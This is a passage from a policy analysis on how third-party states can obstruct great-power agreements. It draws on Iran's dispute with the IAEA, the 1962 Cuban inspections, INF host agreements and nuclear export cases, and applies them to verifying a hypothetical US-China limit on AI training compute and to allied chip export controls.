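Iran also gains from continuing to make the accusation. Its foreign ministry blames the American and Israeli attacks for its dispute with the IAEA, and the bombing did put inspectors at risk. But the agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its duties under any circumstances, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites both during the war and during months without air raids. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran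 at IAEA to let inspections resume*). A government would give the same reasons for refusing access whether it feared another attack or wanted to hide uranium.

### Did the attacks buy time?

Israeli officials and some analysts argue instead that the attacks delayed an Iranian bomb when diplomacy could not, and gave the United States more leverage in the talks. Trump has a similar view. In November 2026, when asked about the war, he said he would do it again because "long term, it's the only answer".

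The IAEA's figures provide a partial test. The February 2021 total is calculated from the increase that Janes, a defence publisher, reports for the next quarter.

| Date | Highest enrichment | Total enriched uranium | Uranium at 60% | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020, before the killing | 4.5% | 2,443 kg | none | Daily on request; Additional Protocol applied provisionally |
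| February 2021, before the Natanz sabotage | 20% | 2,968 kg | none | Iran ends daily access and stops applying the Protocol on 23 February |
| May 2021, after the sabotage | 60% | 3,241 kg | 2.4 kg | Regular visits, but no access to recordings |
| 13 June 2025, as Israel attacked | 60% | 9,875 kg | 441 kg | Enrichment plants visited until 11 June |
| June 2026, during the ceasefire | unknown | unknown | unknown | Bushehr power station only |

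The Natanz sabotage temporarily slowed Iran's production of enriched uranium. The stock grew by 525 kilograms between the November and February reports, but by only 273 kilograms between the February and May reports. The slowdown did not last, and the stock more than tripled over the next four years. The attack also prompted Iran to raise its enrichment level from 20 to 60 per cent, which is far more dangerous, so it is hard to count the sabotage as a net delay.

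The strikes of June 2025 are much better evidence for the Israeli view. Before them, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three working enrichment plants. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three plants, and Iranian officials have said it stopped the country's uranium enrichment. The setback could amount to years.

Nobody can measure the attacks' effect on Iran's nuclear programme, however, because they also ended the inspections. On the day Israel struck, Araghchi wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and the agency has not been able to verify the 441 kilograms of enriched uranium since. Iran's stocks would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, according to Shafaq News. The agency has also seen regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored much of the material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly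 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know where the new Isfahan plant is. Three months of war in 2026 hardly changed the agency's overall picture of the programme, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The Israeli and American attacks damaged a large nuclear programme, but inspectors, who could previously monitor it with some gaps, can no longer see it.

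The claim about American leverage has some support. Iran resumed negotiations in February 2026 and signed the June memorandum after another round of bombing. But in February its leaders were also under pressure from mass protests, an economic crisis and an American military build-up. The war has also given Iran new leverage in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian naval commander put traffic there at five or six vessels a day in December, compared with more than 3,600 a month, or about 120 a day, before the war (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). When Vance wrote to propose talks, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council took the letter as a sign of Iranian victory.

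Pressure works in a negotiation only if the other side expects an agreement to end the pressure. Israel attacked Iran two days before a planned round of talks in 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked two days after a meeting in 2026. Attacks timed so close to talks gave Iran very little reason to think that negotiating would prevent the further bombing it had reason to fear.

### Cause or pretext?

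The 2015 deal collapsed mainly because the United States left it in 2018, and Israel's actions mattered far less. Iran exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment and stockpiles 16 months before Fakhrizadeh died. Without the American withdrawal, the Vienna talks would have been unnecessary, and probably any later talks too.

Renewed American sanctions explain less about inspections. Iran left the IAEA's access in place for more than two years under those sanctions, but cut it back within three months of the assassination. Still, the December law was about sanctions, as its title showed, and its sponsor defended it by complaining that Washington had restored them. The bill's supporters probably already had a draft, since parliament voted on the detailed text two days after the assassination. Khalaji (2020), in *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, asked whether the law was a negotiating tactic, a tool of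 domestic politics or both.

Fakhrizadeh's killing gave deputies who already hated the deal a pretext for the law. Iran International's *Iran Parliament Passes Bill To Escalate Nuclear Standoff* reports that some even blamed the deal for his death. But the killing was also a cause of the law's passage, because it left Rouhani's government, which did not want the law, too isolated to block it.

Iran's move to 60 per cent enrichment passes the test of timing most clearly, but the talks continued. The strikes of June 2025 did end negotiations at once, though those negotiations might have failed anyway. Trump's 60-day deadline had just passed, and the two sides still disagreed about whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. No private American or Iranian records are available to show how close the two sides were to a deal.

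Israel and the United States did not attack Iran's nuclear sites from late June 2025 until the end of February 2026. In those eight months Iran made one agreement with the IAEA and dropped it, and it resumed talks with Washington only in the last few weeks. This does not settle whether the attack derailed the negotiations. The obstacles may always have been sanctions and enrichment, or the attack may have done damage that a pause could not repair, because the pause gave Iran no assurance against another attack.

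The June strikes interrupted diplomacy more directly than any British, French or Chinese weapon had. But they were less unilateral than Rubio's first statement suggested, because President Trump, who had scheduled the talks, knew the strikes were coming and let them happen.

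## Inspections on an ally's territory

Israel used force to interrupt the American talks with Iran. When two great powers agree to inspections on a third party's territory, the third party can also disrupt the bargain just by refusing entry to the inspectors. Fidel Castro's government did this in 1962, within days of the American–Soviet understanding that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

### Castro's refusal

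In October 1962, American aircraft photographed nuclear missile sites that Soviet soldiers were preparing in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade to stop more weapons from arriving. In a letter to Khrushchev on 27 October, he proposed that the Soviet Union remove the missiles under UN supervision. In return, the United States would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba, but only once the UN had made adequate arrangements to ensure both sides kept their commitments. Both American promises therefore depended on Cuba's consent to those arrangements.

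Khrushchev accepted in a radio statement the next day and said he was ready to let UN representatives verify the dismantling. He had warned a day earlier that Cuba would have to agree to any inspection, yet he did not ask Castro before accepting. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Castro and Mikoyan* (1962), Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, later told the Cubans that Moscow had expected an American attack within 24 hours and had no time to exchange coded messages with Havana.

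Cuba was a Soviet partner but not an ally in the sense used here. The two governments planned to publish a defence agreement once the missiles were in place, but never did.

The acting UN secretary-general, U Thant, flew to Havana on 30 October. *Unsung Mediator*, a study of his part in the crisis, records that the American–Soviet understanding had angered Castro. In two days of talks, Castro rejected every form of UN verification. In *Circular telegram 807, October 31*, the American secretary of state, Rusk (1962), told embassies to ask other governments to protest to Cuba or even threaten to break off relations. He told the embassies to present this "factually and not as US pressure".

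Castro repeated his refusal in a speech on 1 November. In *Cable from Dutch Embassy, Havana*, the Dutch ambassador, Boissevain (1962), summarised Castro's argument that if the UN could accept an American promise not to attack, it could also accept, without inspection, a Soviet promise to withdraw the missiles. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN*, U Thant had no suggestion that day for verifying the withdrawal, though one of his officials asked whether Washington still wanted the Red Cross to carry out inspections.

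Moscow sent Mikoyan to change Castro's mind. Zubok, in *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union*, calls Mikoyan's talks in Havana, from 3 to 12 November, a watershed in Soviet-Cuban relations. On 5 November Mikoyan made what he considered a minimal request, that UN representatives be allowed to board Soviet ships in Cuban ports, look at the missiles in the cargo and leave. He argued that nobody would be inspecting Cuba, since a ship counts as the territory of the state that owns it.

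Castro replied that the inspectors would still be working from Cuban soil, and that this would be very insulting. One of his colleagues feared that the Americans would next demand visits to the forests where the missiles had stood. Castro preferred a scheme with UN observers in the United States, Guatemala and other countries as well as Cuba. He even offered to release Moscow from its commitments and let Cuba defend itself. But he asked whether the inspectors could work on the open sea instead, and Mikoyan agreed that they could.

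The two superpowers chose that option. Soviet ships carried the missiles home on deck, and their crews pulled back the covers so that American ships and aircraft could photograph the missiles. The Americans counted 42, the number Moscow had declared. Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev had also agreed to withdraw his Il-28 bombers from Cuba.

### What the refusal cost

Cuba itself bore many of the consequences. Kennedy had made his assurance against an invasion conditional on UN arrangements that were never set up, so he never turned it into a formal pledge. A later White House memorandum, published by the U.S. State Department, describes the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". American aircraft also kept photographing the island because Washington had no other way to check that the missiles stayed away.

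Moscow lost time and bargaining power. Mikoyan told the Cubans that the Soviet Union could remove the missiles in ten days, but that the Americans were happy to take a month because a delay let them prolong the quarantine. He also complained that the Americans kept adding to the list of weapons they wanted removed, including the bombers. Castro's refusal probably did not cause the demand for the bombers, because Kennedy had already mentioned them in his speech of 22 October, more than a week before Castro turned U Thant down.

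The deal survived partly because the missiles it covered were easy to see. A medium-range missile is too long to hide on the deck of a freighter, and Castro complied when Moscow asked him not to fire on American reconnaissance aircraft during the talks. But photographs of departing ships could not show what was still in Cuba. Soviet forces there also had dozens of short-range nuclear warheads, which American intelligence had missed, and these stayed on the island until December.

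The understanding lasted even though nobody had written it down as an agreement. When American officials suspected in 1970 that the Soviet navy was building a submarine base in Cuba, both governments reaffirmed their 1962 commitments. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger reported that Moscow would keep to the understanding if Washington did but would not promise that Soviet submarines would never call at Cuban ports. Because there was no treaty text, the two sides had to settle what the bargain meant as each dispute came up.

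### Consent in advance: the INF host countries

The negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty needed seven other states to consent to inspections on their territory, and obtained that consent before the treaty came into force. They needed it because many of the missiles were based in allied countries. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* places all 429 deployed American intermediate-range missiles at bases in Western Europe, and 146 of the 857 deployed Soviet missiles in East Germany or Czechoslovakia. Soviet inspectors limited to American territory would have seen only missiles in storage.

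Three days after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, each superpower made an agreement with its own allies. The allies then confirmed their consent directly to the other superpower, as the White House explained to the Senate in its *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988).

| Date | States | What the hosts agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 1987, Brussels | United States with Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany | Admit Soviet inspectors |
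| 11 December 1987, Berlin | Soviet Union with East Germany and Czechoslovakia | Admit American inspectors |
| 23 December 1987 and 5 January 1988 | United States with East Germany, then with Czechoslovakia | Confirm their consent to Washington |
| Early 1988 | Soviet Union with the five Western hosts | Confirm their consent to Moscow |

The second step mattered because the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* itself gave each superpower only the other's word about the hosts. In the treaty's inspection protocol, each "takes note of the assurances" it had received from the other. The exchanges of notes gave each superpower the hosts' own word. Parliaments also had a say. Belgium exchanged its notes with Moscow on 19 February 1988, and its government then asked the Chamber of Representatives to approve both commitments.

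The Western text, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, set tight deadlines. A host country had to keep a channel open day and night for notices of inspections. It had 90 minutes to approve the flight plan of a Soviet aircraft and had to help the inspectors reach a site within nine hours of their naming it. The host might learn which site the inspectors had chosen only an hour before they left the airport.

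In return, the hosts could object to inspectors with a criminal record, examine the team's equipment, choose its route and add their own officials to the escort. The United States needed their consent before accepting any change in the inspection rules that affected them. The eastern agreement, printed in East Germany's law gazette as *Abkommen zwischen der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik, der Union der Sozialistischen Sowjetrepubliken* (1989), had similar terms. Moscow had to act to protect a host's interests if the host believed that inspections endangered them.

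The Western countries that hosted US facilities did not become parties to the treaty. The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for those facilities. If Belgium had turned away a Soviet inspection team, the Soviet Union would have had a complaint against the United States, which could not have dismissed the refusal as Belgium's affair. The United States would then have had to take the matter up with Belgium.

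These hosts were also easier to persuade than Castro. They had known about the negotiations from the start, the western ones wanted the treaty, and inspectors were visiting both blocs, which addressed the kind of objection Castro had made to one-sided inspection. The inspections even benefited East Germany, whose leaders were told little by the Soviet Union about the nuclear weapons on their soil. Bange writes in *A Swan Song* that escorting American inspectors gave East German experts a rare look inside Soviet sites.

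The agreements covered only missiles that belonged to the superpowers. They left out West Germany's Pershing 1As and shorter-range missiles owned by East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria. According to Richter, the five owners destroyed their missiles on their own initiative between 1991 and 2002, and no INF inspector checked the destruction.

### How inspectors could check compute

The US and China have announced no joint limit on compute, so what follows is inferred from technical proposals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the two countries could verify a ban on training runs above an agreed size. Their method has two main steps.

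The first step is to find the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

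The second step is to find out what the chips have been doing. A data centre would keep a log of its work, and inspectors would check it, for example by rerunning a sample of the recorded jobs in a facility that both governments trust. The centre would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) were too few for a forbidden training run. Rerunning jobs is difficult because there may be no facility that either government trusts enough to run the other's code there. Power consumption alone is a poor guide to what a chip is doing, especially if a state is trying to disguise it.

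Inspectors could check that a data centre is poorly suited to training large models without reading any code. Such training requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the cables and equipment, but they would have to enter the building.

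### Whose soil and whose data centre

Every inspection needs the consent of the state where it takes place. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in a few countries would make verification easier, since fewer governments would have to take part. Companies have instead been spreading their chips across more countries.

In May 2025 the American company OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. They expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. That July, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik in Norway, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips. They planned to own it equally and named OpenAI as a customer. These plans date from 2025, and the working capacity and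 customers of both sites may have changed since. Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, have rented AI capacity in Malaysia.

Of the three hosts, Norway is an American ally, the United Arab Emirates is an American partner, and Malaysia is allied with neither the United States nor China. Beijing could not make commitments for the Malaysian government any more than Khrushchev could for Castro.

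Ownership is also less clear for data centres than it was for most missiles. The INF Treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, American Presidency Project, 1987) defined a "basing country" as a third country that had housed either superpower's missiles, launchers or support structures. Apart from the West German Pershing 1As, there was little doubt whose missiles those were. A data centre's owner and its customer may come from different countries. If an agreement covered only American-owned sites, Narvik might fall outside it even while an American company was training a model there. A rule based on the customer would cover Narvik, but customers can change from month to month.

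### A Chinese request to inspect

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to keep every training run below 10²⁶ operations. In this invented example, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so a forbidden run would take about 69 million chip-hours. American companies have nine data centres at home with 50,000 chips each. Over 90 days, each centre has 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours. Chinese inspectors account for 95 per cent of these hours, which leaves 5.4 million unexplained at each centre. The total across all nine is about 49 million, too few for a forbidden run even if the centres secretly worked together.

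An American company also owns a tenth centre of the same size in the Netherlands. China asks to inspect it, and the Dutch government refuses. The refusal leaves another 108 million chip-hours unexplained, bringing the total to 157 million, more than twice what a forbidden run would need. China can no longer be sure that the agreement as a whole is being kept, even though the United States has opened every site on its own territory.

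The US government could order the American owner to hand over the centre's records, but it could not issue Dutch visas or tell Dutch police to let Chinese officials through the gate. The Dutch government would have legal reasons to hesitate, because the centre might hold other customers' trade secrets and the personal data of Europeans. European Union law restricts the transfer of personal data outside the bloc. Without a Dutch law or treaty on inspections, a customer could ask a court to stop the visit.

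The security objections might be harder to meet. Dutch ministries could use the same building, and Dutch intelligence would assume that some of the inspectors worked for Chinese intelligence. Aarne and Petrie note that someone who compromises a single protected chip may be able to steal a powerful model. Inspections would expose the secrets of both the United States and the host, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security would apply twice.

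Chinese officials would also have to guess whether the Dutch had refused for their own reasons or because Washington had quietly asked them to. Under a rule like the one in the INF host agreement, they would not need to guess, because the United States would remain responsible for the site either way. Washington could then shut down the centre, move the chips home or persuade the Dutch to admit inspectors on narrower terms. In the example, China would be satisfied if inspectors could account for about 81 per cent of the centre's use. It could also tolerate one centre of up to about 9,600 chips that was completely closed to inspectors. Two closed centres of that size would again be too many, so a general exemption for small sites could fail if companies built enough of them.

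An advance agreement with the Netherlands could copy much of the 1987 text, including the host's right to vet inspectors and examine their equipment. The nine-hour deadline would be less useful. It was hard to dismantle a missile base in nine hours, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete the evidence soon afterwards. Inspectors would need cameras or recording devices that stayed in the building between visits. The INF Treaty provided for permanent monitoring only at one factory in the Soviet Union and one in the United States, so hosts might have to accept more monitoring under an AI agreement than they did in 1987.

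### Checking from a distance

Remote checks might avoid some of these objections, much as the checks at sea did in 1962. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and replies to several servers would narrow the area. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could send the replies while the chip itself was somewhere else.

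Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show how it is being used. To check use, Aarne and Petrie favour adding a secure processor to each AI chip, which could report on the chip's work or block forbidden uses without revealing the code. China would be unlikely to trust a processor that only Americans had designed, but the two countries could each build one and make the chip lock itself if the two processors produced different results. A host such as the Netherlands could then trust the result too, as long as it did not think that Washington and Beijing were working together against it.

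Someone would still have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A manufacturer that needed to alter only a few chips would probably escape this test, though the proposal includes other checks.

A host government could also refuse remote monitoring. It might regard a chip that reports to Beijing from its territory as espionage, or fear that a foreign power could use the same mechanism to switch the chip off, and it could ban the reports by law. American sailors could photograph ships on the open sea without Castro's consent, but chips in a data centre remain under the host's jurisdiction while they are running.

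Scher and Thiergart also thought in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They argued that physical access could often make up for the missing technology. An agreement reached soon would therefore need more visits to data centres than a later one, and so more help from host governments.

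## Exports by allies, from nuclear plants to chipmaking machines

A government that hosts a data centre can obstruct a great-power agreement by keeping inspectors out. One whose companies make chips or chipmaking machines can do so through its export licences, by approving sales that the two powers meant to restrict or refusing sales they had agreed to allow.

How easily an ally can keep a technology flowing or cut it off depends on whether other countries sell the same thing. In the 1970s a country that wanted a nuclear plant could buy one from the United States, France or West Germany, so refusing to sell worked only if all of them refused. A modern chip factory needs machines and materials from several countries at once. Some of these have no substitute, so one supplier can stop the flow whatever the others have promised.

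### A French plant for Pakistan

A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb. In 1974, the year India first tested a nuclear device, Pakistan's atomic energy commission signed a contract for such a plant with the French firm SGN. France had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers had sponsored, and even that treaty did not forbid exporters to sell reprocessing plants, though it required them to put nuclear goods under international safeguards.

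Sarkar (2019) traces the French and German motives in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*. Both countries' nuclear industries needed foreign customers. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, France's share of the nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 to 18 per cent, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent. In July 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign customers. The allies began to doubt that the United States was a reliable supplier, which gave them more reason to develop and sell their own fuel technology. Some of Charles de Gaulle's political heirs also came close to wanting the superpowers' bargain to fail, because they thought the superpowers would be less dominant if there were more nuclear powers.

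President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was more worried about proliferation than his Gaullist prime minister, Jacques Chirac. By September 1975 his government had told the Americans that it would not cancel the contract itself but would not stop them from persuading Pakistan to cancel. If Pakistan withdrew, the French state would owe its industry no compensation, and nobody at home could accuse Giscard of giving in to Washington. The same approach worked with South Korea, which cancelled a similar French contract in January 1976 under American pressure.

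It did not work with Pakistan. In March 1976 the French foreign minister told Kissinger that the sale followed the principles the main exporters had worked out in London, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). In August Kissinger visited both countries to argue against the plant. Indian diplomats in Washington thought his public style had made things worse, because Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, could no longer give up the plant without seeming to surrender. Chirac publicly refused to discuss the matter with Washington, citing French sovereignty.

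Chirac resigned later that month, and the new foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, was more helpful. He told Ford and Kissinger in October that France wanted its policy to look "independent even though it is coordinated with you". In December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, though the Pakistani contract was apparently exempt (Papers Past's *French nuclear decision*). By 1978 France had dropped that contract too. Washington wanted France to say so publicly (State Department's *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978)), but the French feared a row at home and refused (US Embassy Vienna's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978)), so anyone relying on their public statements would have learned of the cancellation late.

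The United States had made concessions to get this cooperation. In May 1976 Kissinger advised Ford to let an American company sell France a CYBER 76 supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme, as an exception to a 1964 ban. He expected this to make France more helpful on exports such as reprocessing plants. Washington also agreed to let France sell reactors to the Soviet Union. To slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, the United States was helping France improve an arsenal that Moscow had tried to count against the American side in the SALT talks two years earlier.

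After losing the French plant, Pakistan looked for another supplier, an aide to Giscard told the US Embassy in Paris. Pakistan was also secretly building a plant to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. In 1979 the Carter administration concluded that Pakistan's work on this plant violated American law on aid to countries importing enrichment technology.

### West Germany's sale to Brazil

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight nuclear power stations over 15 years, along with the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. Brazil had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *From Bonn with love*, Bandarra (2021) values the deal at about 12 billion marks, the largest single export in German history. The Schmidt government wanted work for a nuclear industry that was facing protests at home.

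Brazil first wanted the gas centrifuge, which West Germany had developed with Britain and the Netherlands through their joint company, Urenco. The British and Dutch vetoed the export. West Germany instead offered the "jet nozzle", an experimental method that used vast amounts of electricity. Its negotiators argued that such an inefficient process would be hard to misuse. Bandarra points out that South Africa, which had licensed the same technology, later proved them wrong.

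Kissinger let the deal go ahead. He valued both countries as partners and feared that France would take the contract if West Germany withdrew, which shows how little one supplier's refusal achieves when others are ready to sell. President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, tried hard to stop the sale.

In March 1977 the Soviet ambassador in Bonn asked for the same thing. Der Spiegel reported the visit, and Brazil's ambassador sent the article home (Brazilian Embassy in Bonn, *Brazilian Embassy Cable, Brazilian Ambassador to Bonn Reports on Soviet Pressure*, 1977). According to the magazine, the two superpowers had never before both pressed West Germany in this way, and one Soviet motive was to improve the chances of a SALT agreement. That was a journalist's reading, and Moscow had its own objections to the sale. Gall (1976) describes the first Soviet response as cautious but in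 line with a lasting suspicion of German nuclear intentions. If the magazine was right, though, an American ally's export gave Moscow an easy way to do Washington a favour, so an ally's sale need not divide two powers that both dislike it.

Even together, the superpowers could not make Schmidt cancel the deal with Brazil. Sarkar thinks Washington had little to offer West Germany in exchange, and the German industry had too many firms for a bargain between governments to bind them all. The Dutch got further because, unlike either superpower, they could veto something Brazil needed. Brazil relied on Urenco for enriched uranium until its own plant worked, and the Netherlands at first refused to approve the supply. In 1978 the three Urenco governments compromised and agreed that Brazil would store any plutonium under West German supervision, with access for the Dutch and British on request.

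The treaty was still in force after 50 years, according to the German broadcaster DW, but only one of the eight reactors had started operating by then. Meanwhile, Brazil's navy had secretly developed its own centrifuges.

### The suppliers' group

Kissinger responded to such sales by seeking common rules among the exporters, so that none would lose business to a laxer competitor. In April 1975, officials from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany met in London. The group they formed became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

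According to documents in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join the group without France. French diplomats feared being outvoted or appearing to join a cartel of nuclear "haves". Kissinger therefore promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential, and not apply its decisions to contracts already signed.

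These promises brought France in, but they also excluded the two sales that had caused the most alarm, the Pakistani and Brazilian contracts, which were left to private talks between governments. In November 1975, the seven agreed on guidelines under which suppliers would export items on a "trigger list" only under international safeguards, show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and consult one another about sensitive cases. Canada wanted suppliers to insist on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear plants, not just the imported ones. France refused, and Kissinger would not risk losing France by backing Canada. The guidelines were not binding under international law.

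George Vest, the American official who led much of the work, told Kissinger that the export controls closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself. The controls also left out ordinary industrial goods that have nuclear uses. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that centrifuges need. The United States and Britain then lobbied other suppliers to block such purchases. Even the American arms control agency, which had helped to make this policy, claimed only that the tighter controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years, according to the Wilson Center.

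The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members could not agree on what to do next. They met again only after the Gulf War of 1990–91, when the size of Iraq's nuclear programme shocked them into tougher rules.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also kept common lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries, which they coordinated through a committee in Paris known as COCOM. The Soviet Union was a target of these controls and not a party to them, so COCOM's failures show how goods get past allied controls but not how a treaty between rivals collapses.

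In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines. They could shape ship propellers up to 30 feet across, and smoother propellers make submarines quieter. The company told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler, permitted model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and similarly misled Norway's trade ministry. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, disguised as drilling equipment. The eight machines sold for about $28 million in total, according to prices in King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

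The affair became public in 1987. By one account, an employee of a small Japanese trading firm had reported the sales to COCOM after trying to blackmail his colleagues. Neither government had decided to help the Soviet navy, so this was not a unilateral move in the sense used here. According to The Christian Science Monitor, an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned found that its subsidiary's top managers had authorised the sales. American politicians blamed the parent company and, to a degree, Japan. One member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and others called for a ban on the company's products.

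Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be useful. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials also contradicted each other on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. But Japan could not wait for a better estimate. It barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at a cost of more than $100 million, and began screening applications for such exports in three rounds.

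### Allied chip controls since 2022

Making advanced AI chips depends on companies in several countries. American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Japanese companies supply silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and many other tools. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

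On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Dutch and Japanese companies could have filled part of the gap, but in January 2023 their governments agreed in principle to restrict exports too. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had licensed the sale of one extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to a Chinese customer in 2018, but after American pressure it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, never shipped the machine. In September 2023 the Netherlands also began requiring licences for the more advanced "immersion" machines from the generation before EUV, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

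The Dutch government followed Washington in restricting chipmaking machines, but more slowly. The United States claimed authority over two older ASML models in October 2023, and the Netherlands did not require its own licences for them until September 2024. The Dutch added licensing for some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. In the meantime Chinese factories stocked up, and in 2024 China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales.

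By late 2026 the dispute had spread to machines already in China. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment or face US restrictions. Allies would have 150 days to comply (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026). The bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to Chinese customers, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing could gradually disable factories that China has already paid for.

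The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" and that his country "will not be dictated to". He had lobbied against it in Washington in June, on the second trip by Dutch ministers in a short time (NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026)). The Netherlands also had money at stake. ASML expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Supporters of the bill hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill in December, but at the end of November Sjoerdsma was not sure it would pass.

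On 18 November, the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the next day. If he had wanted to offer Xi easier access to chipmaking equipment, the Dutch government would largely have supported him, but much of Congress would have opposed him. The bill would also put American law behind a Dutch refusal to sell, making it harder for Chinese officials to tell which government was responsible.

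Taiwan, an American partner, runs its own export controls. In June 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its list of foreign entities to which Taiwanese companies may not sell strategic goods without a licence. That September it announced curbs on chip exports to South Africa, which had demanded that Taiwan move its representative office out of the capital. It suspended the curbs within days. The episode showed that Taiwan would consider withholding chips for its own purposes, though the dispute had nothing to do with AI safety.

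### Diversion through third countries

AI chips are also smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Court cases are firmer evidence but cover only the people who were caught. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had been shipped on to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips.

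Diversion can also start at the factory. In October 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying the customer that had apparently ordered the chip.

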